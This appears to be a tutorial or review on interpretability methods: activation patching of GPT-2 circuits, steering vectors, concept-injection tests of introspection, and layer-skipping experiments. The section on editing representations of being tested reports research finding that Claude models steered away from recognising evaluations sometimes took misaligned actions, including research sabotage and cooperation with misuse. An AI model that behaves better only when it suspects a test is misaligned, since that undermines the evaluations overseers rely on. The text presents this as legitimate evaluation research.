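Restoring L9H9 has a larger effect than restoring any other head, but corrupting it barely hurts the intact model. Restoring L9H6 helps, and so does corrupting it. Both can happen because the rest of the network is in a different state each time.

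L5H5 and L8H6 show the opposite pattern. Restoring them does almost nothing, probably because the corrupted sentences use different names. If those names are Alice, Bob and Charlie, a restored induction head can still signal that the name in a certain position is a repeat, but this only changes which of the three names the name movers copy, and none of them is Mary or John. A restored name mover, by contrast, can write "Mary" to the output by itself.

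These averages are precise, with 95% intervals of at most ±0.073 for the pure effects. But for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across sentences is larger than its average, so a head's average score is a poor guide to its effect in any one sentence.

### Backup heads and negative interactions

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their search with the name movers removed and selected the eight heads with the largest direct effect. Only four of these behave like name movers in the intact model. Two others copy both names equally, and two favour the subject.

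One would expect a backup to have a negative interaction, like m in the OR network. Corrupting it in the clean run does little because the name movers are already supplying the answer, while restoring it in the corrupted run supplies something that is missing. All four backups that resemble name movers do have negative interactions. However, if they really duplicate the name movers, corrupting them should do more damage once the name movers are gone. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this:

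| Backup head | Interaction with everything else | Effect of corrupting it, name movers intact | Same, name movers also corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | −0.368 | +0.113 | +0.098 |
| L10H1 | −0.146 | +0.110 | +0.127 |
| L9H0 | −0.100 | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| L10H6 | −0.132 | +0.177 | +0.274 |
| L10H2 | −0.074 | +0.052 | +0.312 |
| L11H2 | +0.002 | −0.359 | +0.237 |

Losing the name movers makes almost no difference to L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0. The clearest backups in this test are L10H2, whose interaction is small, and L11H2, whose interaction is practically zero. L11H2 normally pushes towards the wrong name but starts to help when the name movers are gone.

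A negative interaction means that a component has less effect when everything else is clean, which can happen even when components aren't redundant. One example is y = m / (1 + b), where m and b again go from 0 to 1. Restoring m in the corrupted run raises y from 0 to 1, while corrupting m in the clean run lowers y from 1/2 to 0, so the interaction is −1/2. But b can't replace m, because y is zero whenever m is zero. It only shrinks the contribution of m, much as the rescaling step before the logits shrinks every contribution when the norm of the residual stream grows. To show that two components are redundant, a researcher has to remove both and compare the damage with that from removing each alone.

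Removing the name movers does so little partly because other heads stop counteracting them. The negative name mover L10H7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but raises it by 0.27 once the name movers are corrupted, so it contributes to self-repair even though it is not a backup head.

### How far the two rankings agree

Researchers often rank heads by their scores and keep the top ones as a circuit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the ranking from restoring with the ranking from corrupting, using a correlation that is 1 when the two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

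| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, the two names exchanged | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
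| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The rankings agree when the two inputs are very similar, as the curvature formula predicts. For the same model and task, the correlation between the rankings can be 0.919 or 0.509 depending only on how the researcher corrupts the sentence. The correlation weights every head equally, so low values may partly reflect changes in the order of heads that have hardly any effect.

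But some important heads also rank very differently depending on whether they are restored or corrupted. With three unrelated names, all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 when corrupted, but only one of them, L5H5, does when restored, at 19th. The four backup heads that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th when restored and between 15th and 128th when corrupted.

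Choosing very similar inputs would make the two directions agree, but the ranking would still be incomplete. If we only swap the two names, the corrupted sentence still repeats a name, and the ranking from corrupting then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues more generally that a circuit depends not only on the model but also on the sampled inputs and how they are perturbed, because the scores behind the circuit vary with both.

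### What a swap locates, and why scores don't add up

A swap locates a place where the difference between two inputs affects the output, given the state of everything else. The model may first compute that difference somewhere else. In the Nobel example, restoring the last neuron was enough, even though an earlier head had to copy "Nobel". *Weight Patching* (2026) describes activation patching as identifying where information becomes causally effective during inference, and swaps weights between two models to look for that information's source.

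It is tempting to add up the scores of several components to estimate what they do together. The two tiny networks show why this fails. Treat b as a second component that the researcher can corrupt:

```
                             corrupt m    corrupt b    sum    corrupt both
y = ReLU(m + b − 1)              1            1         2          1
y = 1 − ReLU(1 − m − b)          0            0         0          1
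```

For two components A and B, the joint effect is NIE(A) + NIE(B) plus a cross-interaction, which is −1 in the AND network and +1 in the OR network. Larger groups also have an interaction for every set of three or more components. A group of 26 heads has about 67 million interaction terms, and measuring the heads one at a time reveals none of them.

When each of GPT-2 small's 26 circuit heads is corrupted separately, the effects on the logit difference add up to 5.66. The effects of restoring them separately add up to 3.51. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues corrupted all 26 together, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they corrupted all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. In 860 of the 1,000 pairs, corrupting every head reduced the logit difference less than corrupting only the circuit.

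Corrupting only the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so these heads help the intact model. Once the circuit is corrupted, they shift the output towards the wrong name, and corrupting them as well raises the difference by 1.08. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52.

MLPs interact too. In a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a second year so that it is later than the first, replacing the output of MLP 1 with an average lowered the score by 0.374, and doing the same to MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891, so each partly compensates for the loss of the other. Zhang and Nanda found a similar excess when they restored MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts. Restoring three, five or ten neighbouring MLPs together had a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the separate effects. They recommend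 restoring single layers first, and treating the result for a group as a property of the whole group.

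## Adding a direction and varying its strength

A swap inserts whatever a component computed for a second input, so the researcher can't choose how large the change is. Steering allows that choice. It adds a multiple of a fixed direction v to an activation h:

```
h' = h + αv
```

The researcher picks the direction v, the strength α, and the layer and token positions where αv is added. A negative α pushes the activation the opposite way. Since α can take any value, the experiment can produce a curve of responses instead of a single difference.

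### Three sources of a direction

One way to obtain v is DiffMean, the difference between two average activations described earlier. Another is to use the weight vector of a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts the property from the activation. Moving h along this vector raises the probe's score.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors out of a large fixed set, plus an error:

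```
h = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + ... + error        (most of the z's are zero)
```

Each vector d with its coefficient z is a feature, and people or language models label it by looking at the texts where z is high. To steer with feature j, a researcher can add a multiple of d_j to h. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, instead set z_j to α times the largest coefficient at that token, because the same constant can have very different effects on different tokens. They then rebuild the activation from the coefficients, which drops the error term, so h changes a little even if no coefficient changes. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, keep the error term and change only the chosen feature.

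The size of the edit depends on the length of v as well as on α. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) scales v to length one and multiplies it by the length of h, so α = 0.5 moves the activation by half its length. Bhalla and colleagues compare methods by the normalised distance between the original and edited activations.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose four sentences produce these activations at some layer:

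```
polite        (6, 11), (8, 13)      average (7, 12)
not polite    (1, 13), (3, 11)      average (2, 12)

v = (7, 12) − (2, 12) = (5, 0)
```

A new sentence has h = (0, 12), and the next layer divides the activation by its length before using it:

| α | h + αv | Length | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 12) | 12 | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (5, 12) | 13 | (0.38, 0.92) |
| 7 | (35, 12) | 37 | (0.95, 0.32) |

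Multiplying the strength by seven multiplies the effect on the first coordinate by only two and a half, and that coordinate can never exceed 1. Rescaling also cuts the second coordinate to a third of its value. If the second coordinate carries the topic of the sentence, later layers receive much less information about the topic. As α grows, the rescaled activation approaches (1, 0) for every input. This may be one reason why strongly steered models write text that has little to do with the prompt.

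The direction also depends on the examples. If the polite sentences had also been longer, with an average of (7, 17), v would be (5, 5), and adding it at any strength would increase both politeness and length.

### Reading a strength curve

Near α = 0, the curve is almost straight, and its slope is the gradient of the output along v. Guo and colleagues found that gradients closely predict the effect of small steering steps. Farther from zero, the curve usually bends and can reverse direction.

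In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found such a turn in Mamba, a language model that uses a recurrent state instead of attention. They multiplied selected activations by a constant k, which is the same as adding (k − 1)h. In a search over factors from 0.1 to 100, performance was best at 5 and next best at 2, and other values made it worse. Someone who tried only 100 would have concluded that amplifying these activations harms performance. With the factors chosen on general text, the edit improved scores by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks.

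Researchers should plot side effects at each strength alongside the intended effect. Side effects include less coherent text and lower accuracy on an unrelated task. If researchers compare 50 combinations of layer and strength using noisy measurements, the highest score will be partly due to luck, so they should choose the combination on one set of inputs and measure its effect on another.

The necessary control is to add a random vector of the same length as v. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to h, so adding it lengthens the activation and, after rescaling, shrinks everything else, as adding v did in the example. If random vectors change the behaviour just as much, the size of the push causes the change, not the meaning of v. A shorter random vector would be a weak control, like the median-sized activations in Llama 2.

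Even a matched random vector may be too easy a comparison, because most random directions may have little effect on later layers. Researchers can also compare against vectors for unrelated concepts or randomly chosen SAE features. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) argues for matching the impact of the disturbance, which researchers can do when they have the model's weights.

### Responding to a direction and using it

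Adding a direction v to a network's activations can change its output even if the network never uses v on ordinary inputs. Suppose a network outputs y = 3a + b, where a is zero on every ordinary input. Adding v = (1, 0) with strength s to the activation (a, b) always raises y by 3s, and a random direction of the same length usually has less effect. This shows that the network can respond to v. To show that it normally uses v, a researcher has to find that activations vary along v on ordinary inputs and that removing this variation changes the behaviour.

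How a feature varies across ordinary activations also doesn't reliably predict what editing it will do. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which the probability of "Turkish" was 0.349. Zeroing the SAE feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability. Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large. They picked this example after the fact to illustrate the point, but the pattern held more widely. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, they tried to predict whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output. Gradients gave the right sign in 91–97% of cases, and linear probes fitted to ordinary activations did so in 17–35%. The probes may do worse than chance because they use only the last token position and predict no change for a feature that is active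 elsewhere.

### Concept injection

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used steering to test whether a model can report on its own activations. Such reports are usually hard to check because nobody knows which concepts the model is representing. When researchers add a known concept vector, they can check whether the model reports that concept.

Lindsey made vectors for 50 words. For each word, he recorded the activation just before the response to "Tell me about {word}" and subtracted the average over 100 other words. He then told the model that a researcher would inject a "thought" on half of the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, he added the word's vector from just before the question through the end of the answer. A second model judged the answers, counting one as a success only if it was coherent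 and claimed a detection before or while naming the right concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with an injection strength of 2 at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. On 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models gave a false positive. This result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 3%, which is far below 20%.

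The controls gave a more complicated picture:

- Lindsey injected the same vectors during 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. "Yes" answers did not become more common.
- Random vectors had to be longer before the model noticed any, and at the length of a concept vector at strength 8 they succeeded on 9 of 100 trials.
- Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones at strength 4. The words the model named for random and reversed vectors followed no clear pattern.
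- When the prompt asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

Adding a random vector can produce a report even though the vector has no known meaning. Random vectors were less effective than concept vectors, though, so the effect depends on more than the vector's length.

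In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model's answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. When he added the "bread" vector to activations before the forced word, the model more often said the word was intentional. As a control, he added the vector after the forced word, which had no similar effect. Whether the model says it meant the word therefore depends on what it had computed before the word appeared, not just on whether "bread" is active somewhere.

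### Replications and the problem of "yes"

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the first experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The ranges below show results averaged over strengths, from the least effective layer to the most effective.

| Model | Claims a detection | Names the right concept | False positives without injection |
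|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

These rates exclude incoherent responses, which become more common as the strength rises. If only a tenth of the responses are coherent, a 50% detection rate means detection in 5% of all trials. Lederman and Mahowald also kept only strengths whose peak detection rate reached 25%, which raises the averages.

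When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, regardless of the injected vector. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On their account, the models sometimes name the right word because the added vector makes that word more likely. Consistent with this, mentioning the concept in the prompt beforehand improved identification more than detection at every layer.

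Some of the apparent detections may only reflect a general tendency to answer yes after injection. At many layers, injection made Qwen answer yes just as often when the question was whether *another* model had received an injected thought. At one of the better layers, it answered yes on 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and on 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the question about its own injected thought, so Lederman and Mahowald still find an effect at that layer beyond the tendency to answer yes.

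*Introspection or entropy?* is more sceptical. It covers 14 open models and measures the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", which can change when the answer doesn't. Suppose an injection adds 3 to this difference on two questions:

```
"Is the Earth flat?"          −8 → −5     probability of yes   0.03% → 0.7%
"Do you detect a thought?"    −1 → +2     probability of yes   27%   → 88%
```

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Lindsey's control could miss a general push towards "yes". Across the 14 models, injection moved answers to the detection question no further on average than answers to unrelated factual questions (a difference of 0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.138 to 0.163). The difference varied widely between models, from +4.14 for one Qwen model to −2.83 for another. Injection also tended to push answers towards "no" on questions where "yes" was obviously correct,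 so it seems to make models less certain in general. In a further test, the question was about one concept, and the injected vector was for either that concept or a very different one. No model answered "yes" significantly more often when the two concepts matched.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) likewise attributes the whole effect in Llama 3.1 8B to a general shift towards answering yes, but adds that much larger models such as Claude Opus 4 may not have this problem. Lederman and Mahowald found the opposite shift on ordinary "no" questions in their two large models, but they measured it at intermediate layers, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

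A model that tends to answer yes can appear to detect an injected concept. Asking a question without a yes-or-no answer avoids this problem. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* injects a concept at one of ten positions and asks the model which one. All three models tested beat the 10% expected from guessing, but they did poorly when the concept's name appeared at the position as ordinary text instead. But a model could locate a disturbance without representing its own state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections and asks whether they do more than react to an irregularity and report it.

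Training can make detection much more reliable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model that detected 95.5% of injections with no false positives, and *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to name injected concepts. But fine-tuning may add a mechanism that the original network didn't have.

### Editing representations of being tested

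Developers test how models behave before releasing them, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Asking a model whether it is being tested doesn't show whether it had already recognised the test, because the question itself suggests one, as *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, instead weakens a model's internal representations of being tested and measures whether its behaviour changes.

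For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), researchers used SAE features and differences between contrasting descriptions, for example that the assistant is being tested or is talking to a user. They steered away from the "test" side. The model then said less often that it was in a test, but its behaviour changed only in some evaluations:

- In invented scenarios that offer an opportunity to misbehave, misaligned actions became more frequent with some vectors. The rate never exceeded that of the older Claude Sonnet 4, about 11%.
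- In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unedited model always mentioned a test and never misbehaved. Steering led to misaligned actions in one or a few of the 50, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4.
- In scenarios about financial crimes, the unedited model mentioned a test 10% of the time. Misaligned actions stayed at zero with and without steering.

A count of zero in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%, so the sabotage result could be chance. In a separate set of simulated conversations, which had a better control, the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random SAE features at the same strength.

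Anthropic lists other explanations for the changes. A vector might represent ethical behaviour as well as being tested, just as the politeness vector also added length, although the contrasting descriptions didn't mention good or bad conduct. In one transcript, the edit may have damaged the model's reasoning. And if awareness of a test improves behaviour, it might only be reminding the model of its principles, without any strategic deception.

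Anthropic also checked whether the features matter when nobody edits them. On 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, the features' activations predicted misaligned actions weakly, but better than chance. This suggests that the features play some role in ordinary behaviour, though most of the variation between responses has other causes.

Later models gave different results. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that in the tests described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. Hua objects that the researchers edited only the middle layer and that the model still sometimes mentioned a test. A reply in the same thread warns that eliminating these mentions might only make the model less willing to talk about tests that still influence it.

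In February 2026, Anthropic repeated several kinds of evaluation while steering Claude Opus 4.6, including a biology knowledge test that could also reveal general damage from the edit. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the finding that steering modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic offers two interpretations, both consistent with this result. The model may behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use.

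The pattern was similar for Claude Mythos Preview, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026). According to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, cooperation with misuse rose, deception and power-seeking changed little, and the steered model still misbehaved less than the unedited Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions significantly more often than earlier models that it is being tested.

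### Steering compared with prompting

Bhalla and colleagues measured how reliably different directions work on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B. They wrote 210 open-ended prompts that leave room for many topics, such as the start of a haiku, and steered the models towards particular topics. They gave the text one score for whether the topic appeared and another for whether the text stayed coherent and relevant. Success varied by topic and model, and edits strong enough to work often damaged the text. Asking for the topic in the prompt gave a better combination of the two scores.

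For simple topics, directions taken from the matrix that produces the logits worked better than probes or SAE features. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that probes pick up accidental differences between their training examples, and that many SAE features are mislabeled. A steering experiment may therefore fail because v was a poor direction for the concept, even if the model does represent it.

If prompting works better than steering, that is a serious weakness of steering for someone who wants to control a model. It matters less for someone studying the model, because a prompt changes activations throughout the network and doesn't test any particular direction. Prompting is still a useful comparison. If a prompt makes the model write about Paris but barely moves the activation along the supposed Paris direction, then steering produces the same text in a different way. The comparison is most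 useful at high steering strengths, where the edited activations are least likely to resemble any that a prompt could produce.

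## Following a disturbance through layers and generated tokens

Researchers can compare an edited run with an unedited one at every layer, as well as at the output, to see where the effect of an edit grows, where it fades, and whether it is still there several tokens after the edit has stopped.

### Growth and decay across layers

Let h_l be the residual stream at layer l in the unedited run, and h'_l the stream at the same layer after an edit at layer k. The disturbance is the difference between them:

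```
d_l = h'_l − h_l        for l = k, k+1, k+2, ...
```

Suppose the disturbance has length 1 at layer k, and every later layer multiplies its length by the same factor:

| Factor per layer | At the edit | 1 layer later | 2 layers | 3 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.375 | 57.7 |

If the disturbance doesn't change the outputs of later layers, the factor is 1, because each layer adds its output to the stream and leaves the rest in place. A factor of 0.5 means that each layer's output cancels half of the disturbance that reaches it, and a factor of 1.5 means that the output adds another half.

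In trained networks, the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks varies from layer to layer. *Chaos in reason* (2026) started several runs of a language model from slightly different versions of one token's vector. The differences grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network, and shrank in the last layers. The effect of a disturbance also depends on its direction. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) disturbed the residual stream once, about an eighth of the way through the network. Halving the stream's components along thousands of dimensions changed the next-token probabilities about as much as randomising its components in a subspace with only about four dimensions.

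The result also depends on how researchers measure the disturbance. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a steering vector and found that the edited stream gradually returned to the direction of the unedited one. That alone is weak evidence that later layers removed the vector, because the stream usually gets longer with depth, and even a disturbance of constant length would make up a shrinking part of it. But the component of the disturbance along the added vector also decayed exponentially, so later layers did reduce that component.

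*Detecting the Disturbance* gives this decay as part of the reason vectors added at late layers fail to influence the output. But a vector added earlier passes through more of the layers that weaken it, so the decay can't explain why late vectors have less effect. An early vector probably works because other layers respond to it before it fades, and their responses point in other directions.

### Changing the size of the disturbance

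Researchers can also keep the layer fixed and vary the size of the disturbance. If later layers corrected every small error, the response would be flat at first and rise only beyond some threshold. *Chaos in reason* looked at how the difference in the middle layers depended on the initial difference, r, and fitted

```
later difference ∝ r^0.993        (uncertainty in the exponent: 0.007)
```

An exponent of 1 means that doubling the disturbance doubles the later difference, so the fit shows no such threshold. The curve flattened for the smallest disturbances, but rounding caused this. The model used 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.0005 apart between 0.5 and 1, so the later difference couldn't shrink below roughly that size.

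The text a model generates can stay the same even when its activations change in proportion to the edit. Suppose the top two tokens have logits of 5.0 and 4.6, and the program always picks the higher one. A disturbance that narrows the gap by 0.3 doesn't change the token, but a shift of 0.5 reverses their order and does. A researcher who looks only at the text would find a range of edit sizes that seem to have no effect, even though the logits change throughout that range.

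### Skipping and swapping layers

Skipping a layer means leaving its output out of the running sum. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) skipped a transformer's layers one at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Skipping any other layer barely raised perplexity.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) skipped single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, then tested the edited models on a million tokens of text. The edited models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. The first layer was again an exception, since skipping or swapping it left the model extremely uncertain about the next token. In Pythia, swapping the last two layers had a similar effect.

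In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less damage than skipping one. The running sum suggests why. If A and B are the functions that two neighbouring layers compute, then

```
normal order     x + A(x) + B(x + A(x))
swapped          x + B(x) + A(x + B(x))
B skipped        x + A(x)
```

When neither layer's output depends much on the other's, the first two lines are both close to x + A(x) + B(x), while skipping B removes B's contribution. Lad and colleagues propose that language models go through four stages: combining tokens into words and names, building up features, turning those features into predictions, and sharpening the final prediction. They based this partly on other measurements, such as how much attention goes to nearby tokens, and they describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy.

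Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time and measured how each later layer responded. If c_l = h_(l+1) − h_l is what layer l normally adds to the stream and c'_l is what it adds after the skip, then

```
relative change in layer l = |c_l − c'_l| / |c_l|
```

They took the largest change over all positions and prompts so that a layer needed only occasionally would still show up. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar ratio but first averages each layer's contribution over positions, so opposite changes at two positions can cancel.

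Csordás and colleagues skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, but affected the prediction about as much as skipping an early one. They conclude that the later layers mostly refine the current prediction independently of each other. Late layers also add less relative to the size of the residual stream, so skipping one is a smaller disturbance. That may explain part of the small effect on later layers, but probably not all of it, because the effect on the prediction was not similarly small.

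*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found a similar pattern in models of protein sequences. In the largest version of ESM2, skipping many layers in the second half barely affected later ones. But models that don't generate sequences in order also had a group of early layers with little effect, so influence doesn't always decline steadily with depth.

### Running layers in a different order

*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) searched for layer sequences that skip some groups of layers and repeat others, without changing any weights. For a single input, several such sequences can give a correct answer. Many are shorter than the normal sequence, and some correct an error the model would otherwise make. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) repeated the search on six models. At every difficulty level of a maths dataset, skipping layers improved accuracy, repeating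 them improved it more, and combining the two improved it most.

A search that tries many layer sequences on each question will find some correct answers by luck. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* gives better evidence by training a small network to predict the sequence from the input. The predicted sequences also beat the normal run, including on benchmarks unlike the training data.

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* reports that harder questions depend more on skipping and repeating layers. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that a model uses later layers for harder problems. The two findings are compatible because Csordás and colleagues measured which layers the normal run depends on, while the first paper searched for what the same layers can do in another order.

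Layers aren't interchangeable, however. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) took a model that makes predictions from tables of data and replaced a sequence of different layers with repeated copies of one. Over the original layers, the activations became 2.85 times more compressed, meaning that they spread over fewer directions, and a measure of how well the layers separate the classes rose by 2.53. With the repeated layer, the activations became only 1.05 times more compressed, and the separation measure rose by 0.84.

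### Withdrawing a visual cue at successive depths

Skipping a layer affects everything the layer does at once. To follow one piece of information, researchers can edit only the positions where it entered the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, did this with image classifiers that rely on misleading cues, using the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

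In their Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell land birds from water birds. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, so a classifier can use the background instead of the bird. UrbanCars has two such cues, the background and an object near the car. Wang and Lu made a second version of each image, either by swapping the background for one of the opposite type or by removing the object. They kept only pairs in which this lowered the logit of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5. They then patched activations from the second image into the original run, one layer at a time and only at the cue's positions. They call the resulting score "withdrawability", where z is the logit of the originally predicted class:

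```
W_l = (z_original − z_edited) / (z_original − z_without_cue)
```

As with the rescaled patching effect described earlier, a value of 1 means that editing this layer removes as much of the cue's effect as changing the image does.

Early edits removed much of the effect, while late edits removed little of it. Wang and Lu call a cue "locked in" once W falls to 0.2 or below and stays there for at least three consecutive layers.

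| Dataset | Model | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in (0 = start, 1 = end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 |

Lock-in means that the cue's influence has spread beyond its original positions. The cue can still be removed, since replacing all the activations at that layer would give exactly the output for the second image.

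In the vision transformer, part of this result follows from the design. Wang and Lu never replace the class token, and a standard vision transformer classifies the image from that token alone. Editing the patches after the last block therefore can't change the output, whatever the network has learned. It is more informative that the edit loses most of its effect so early. A standard ResNet-50 averages over all positions at the end, so its design doesn't guarantee the decline.

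Wang and Lu also measured "locality", the share of the difference between the two runs that remains at the cue's positions. They count locality as having fallen when it drops to half its starting value, and W when it drops to 0.2. In 79.6–88.5% of the pairs where both measures reached these thresholds, locality did so first, but it would have done so even if both had declined at the same rate.

The controls support a role for the cue's positions. Replacing the background with another of the same type didn't reproduce the pattern, and neither did editing random regions. Editing neighbouring regions had an intermediate effect. When Wang and Lu enlarged the edited region, lock-in came later but remained common. They also tried a second method of choosing the new background. On 2,312 pairs, the lock-in depths under the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.79 and a median difference of 0.11.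 The random regions must be as large as the cue and not overlap it, so this control is impossible when the background fills more than half of the image.

Wang and Lu also trained a small module to fill in the activations at the cue's positions from the surrounding ones, keeping the classifier's weights fixed. On the hardest combination of object and cues, editing at the best layer before lock-in gave accuracy 6.1–8.6 points higher than editing at the best layer after it. But they trained the module only at layers before each image's lock-in, which may partly explain why it did worse at later layers.

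### Holding three coordinates fixed in Llama 3

Later layers can restore what an edit at a single layer removed. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, prevents this by setting the three coordinates with massive activations at every layer to either zero or their median for that layer. In Llama 3 8B, the average share of attention going to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049, so the attention sink practically disappeared. Attention from each token to itself and to the previous token hardly changed. Fixing three random coordinates had no visible effect.

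The preprint also asks whether the sink dampens differences between token positions. A head's attention weights form a matrix that replaces the value at each position with a weighted average of values at that position and earlier ones. If every position attends only to the first token, one multiplication makes all positions the same. With other matrices, a difference can grow for a few steps before it dies out. A small matrix (not an attention matrix) shows how:

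```
M = | 0.5  2.0 |        start with (0, 1)
    | 0.0  0.5 |

length after 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 multiplications:
1.00, 2.06, 2.02, 1.51, 1.00, 0.63
```

Each coordinate halves at every step, but the second also feeds into the first, so the vector doubles in length before it shrinks. This temporary growth is called transient amplification. The preprint subtracts the part of the attention matrix that sends everything to the first token (the sink), then measures the amplification with the Kreiss constant, a lower bound on the greatest growth that repeated multiplication can produce. In Llama the constant rose from 1.4 to 7.4, so without the sink, some pattern of differences can grow at least 7.4-fold before it fades.

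The preprint obtains a value close to 7.4 by randomly shuffling each position's attention weights, which suggests that the edit removed damping and didn't create unusual amplification. The constant also describes one attention matrix multiplied by itself repeatedly, without the MLPs or the running sum, so it doesn't predict that a disturbance in the real network would grow sevenfold.

The result depended on the architecture:

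| Model | Attention to the first token | Kreiss constant | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.675 → 0.049 | 1.41 → 7.44 | 3.2 → 14.1 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.547 → 0.550 | 1.94 → 2.40 | 3.8 → 8.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.640 → 0.713 | 1.63 → 1.14 | 3.4 → 9.2 |

The edited Llama 3 had a higher loss than the 11.8 or so it would get by guessing evenly among its roughly 128,000 possible tokens. Its sink disappeared, but a general breakdown doesn't seem to be enough to remove a sink, since GPT-2 and Pythia were also badly damaged and kept theirs.

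### How an edit outlasts itself in generated text

Suppose a researcher edits the activations at layer 12 for the fifth token of a text and then removes the hook. The model still uses the altered keys and values stored for that token when it processes later tokens. These stored numbers are the same when it processes the five-hundredth token as when it processes the sixth, though they may receive less attention. An edit after the last layer changes no stored keys or values, so it can affect later text only by changing the selected token.

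Once one token differs, the two runs are processing different texts, and the difference between their activations no longer comes only from the stored values. Researchers can separate the two routes:

| Keys and values at the edited position | Tokens | Effect that remains |
|---|---|---|
| kept from the edited run | the same in both runs | through the stored activations |
| recomputed without the edit | kept from the edited run | through the text |

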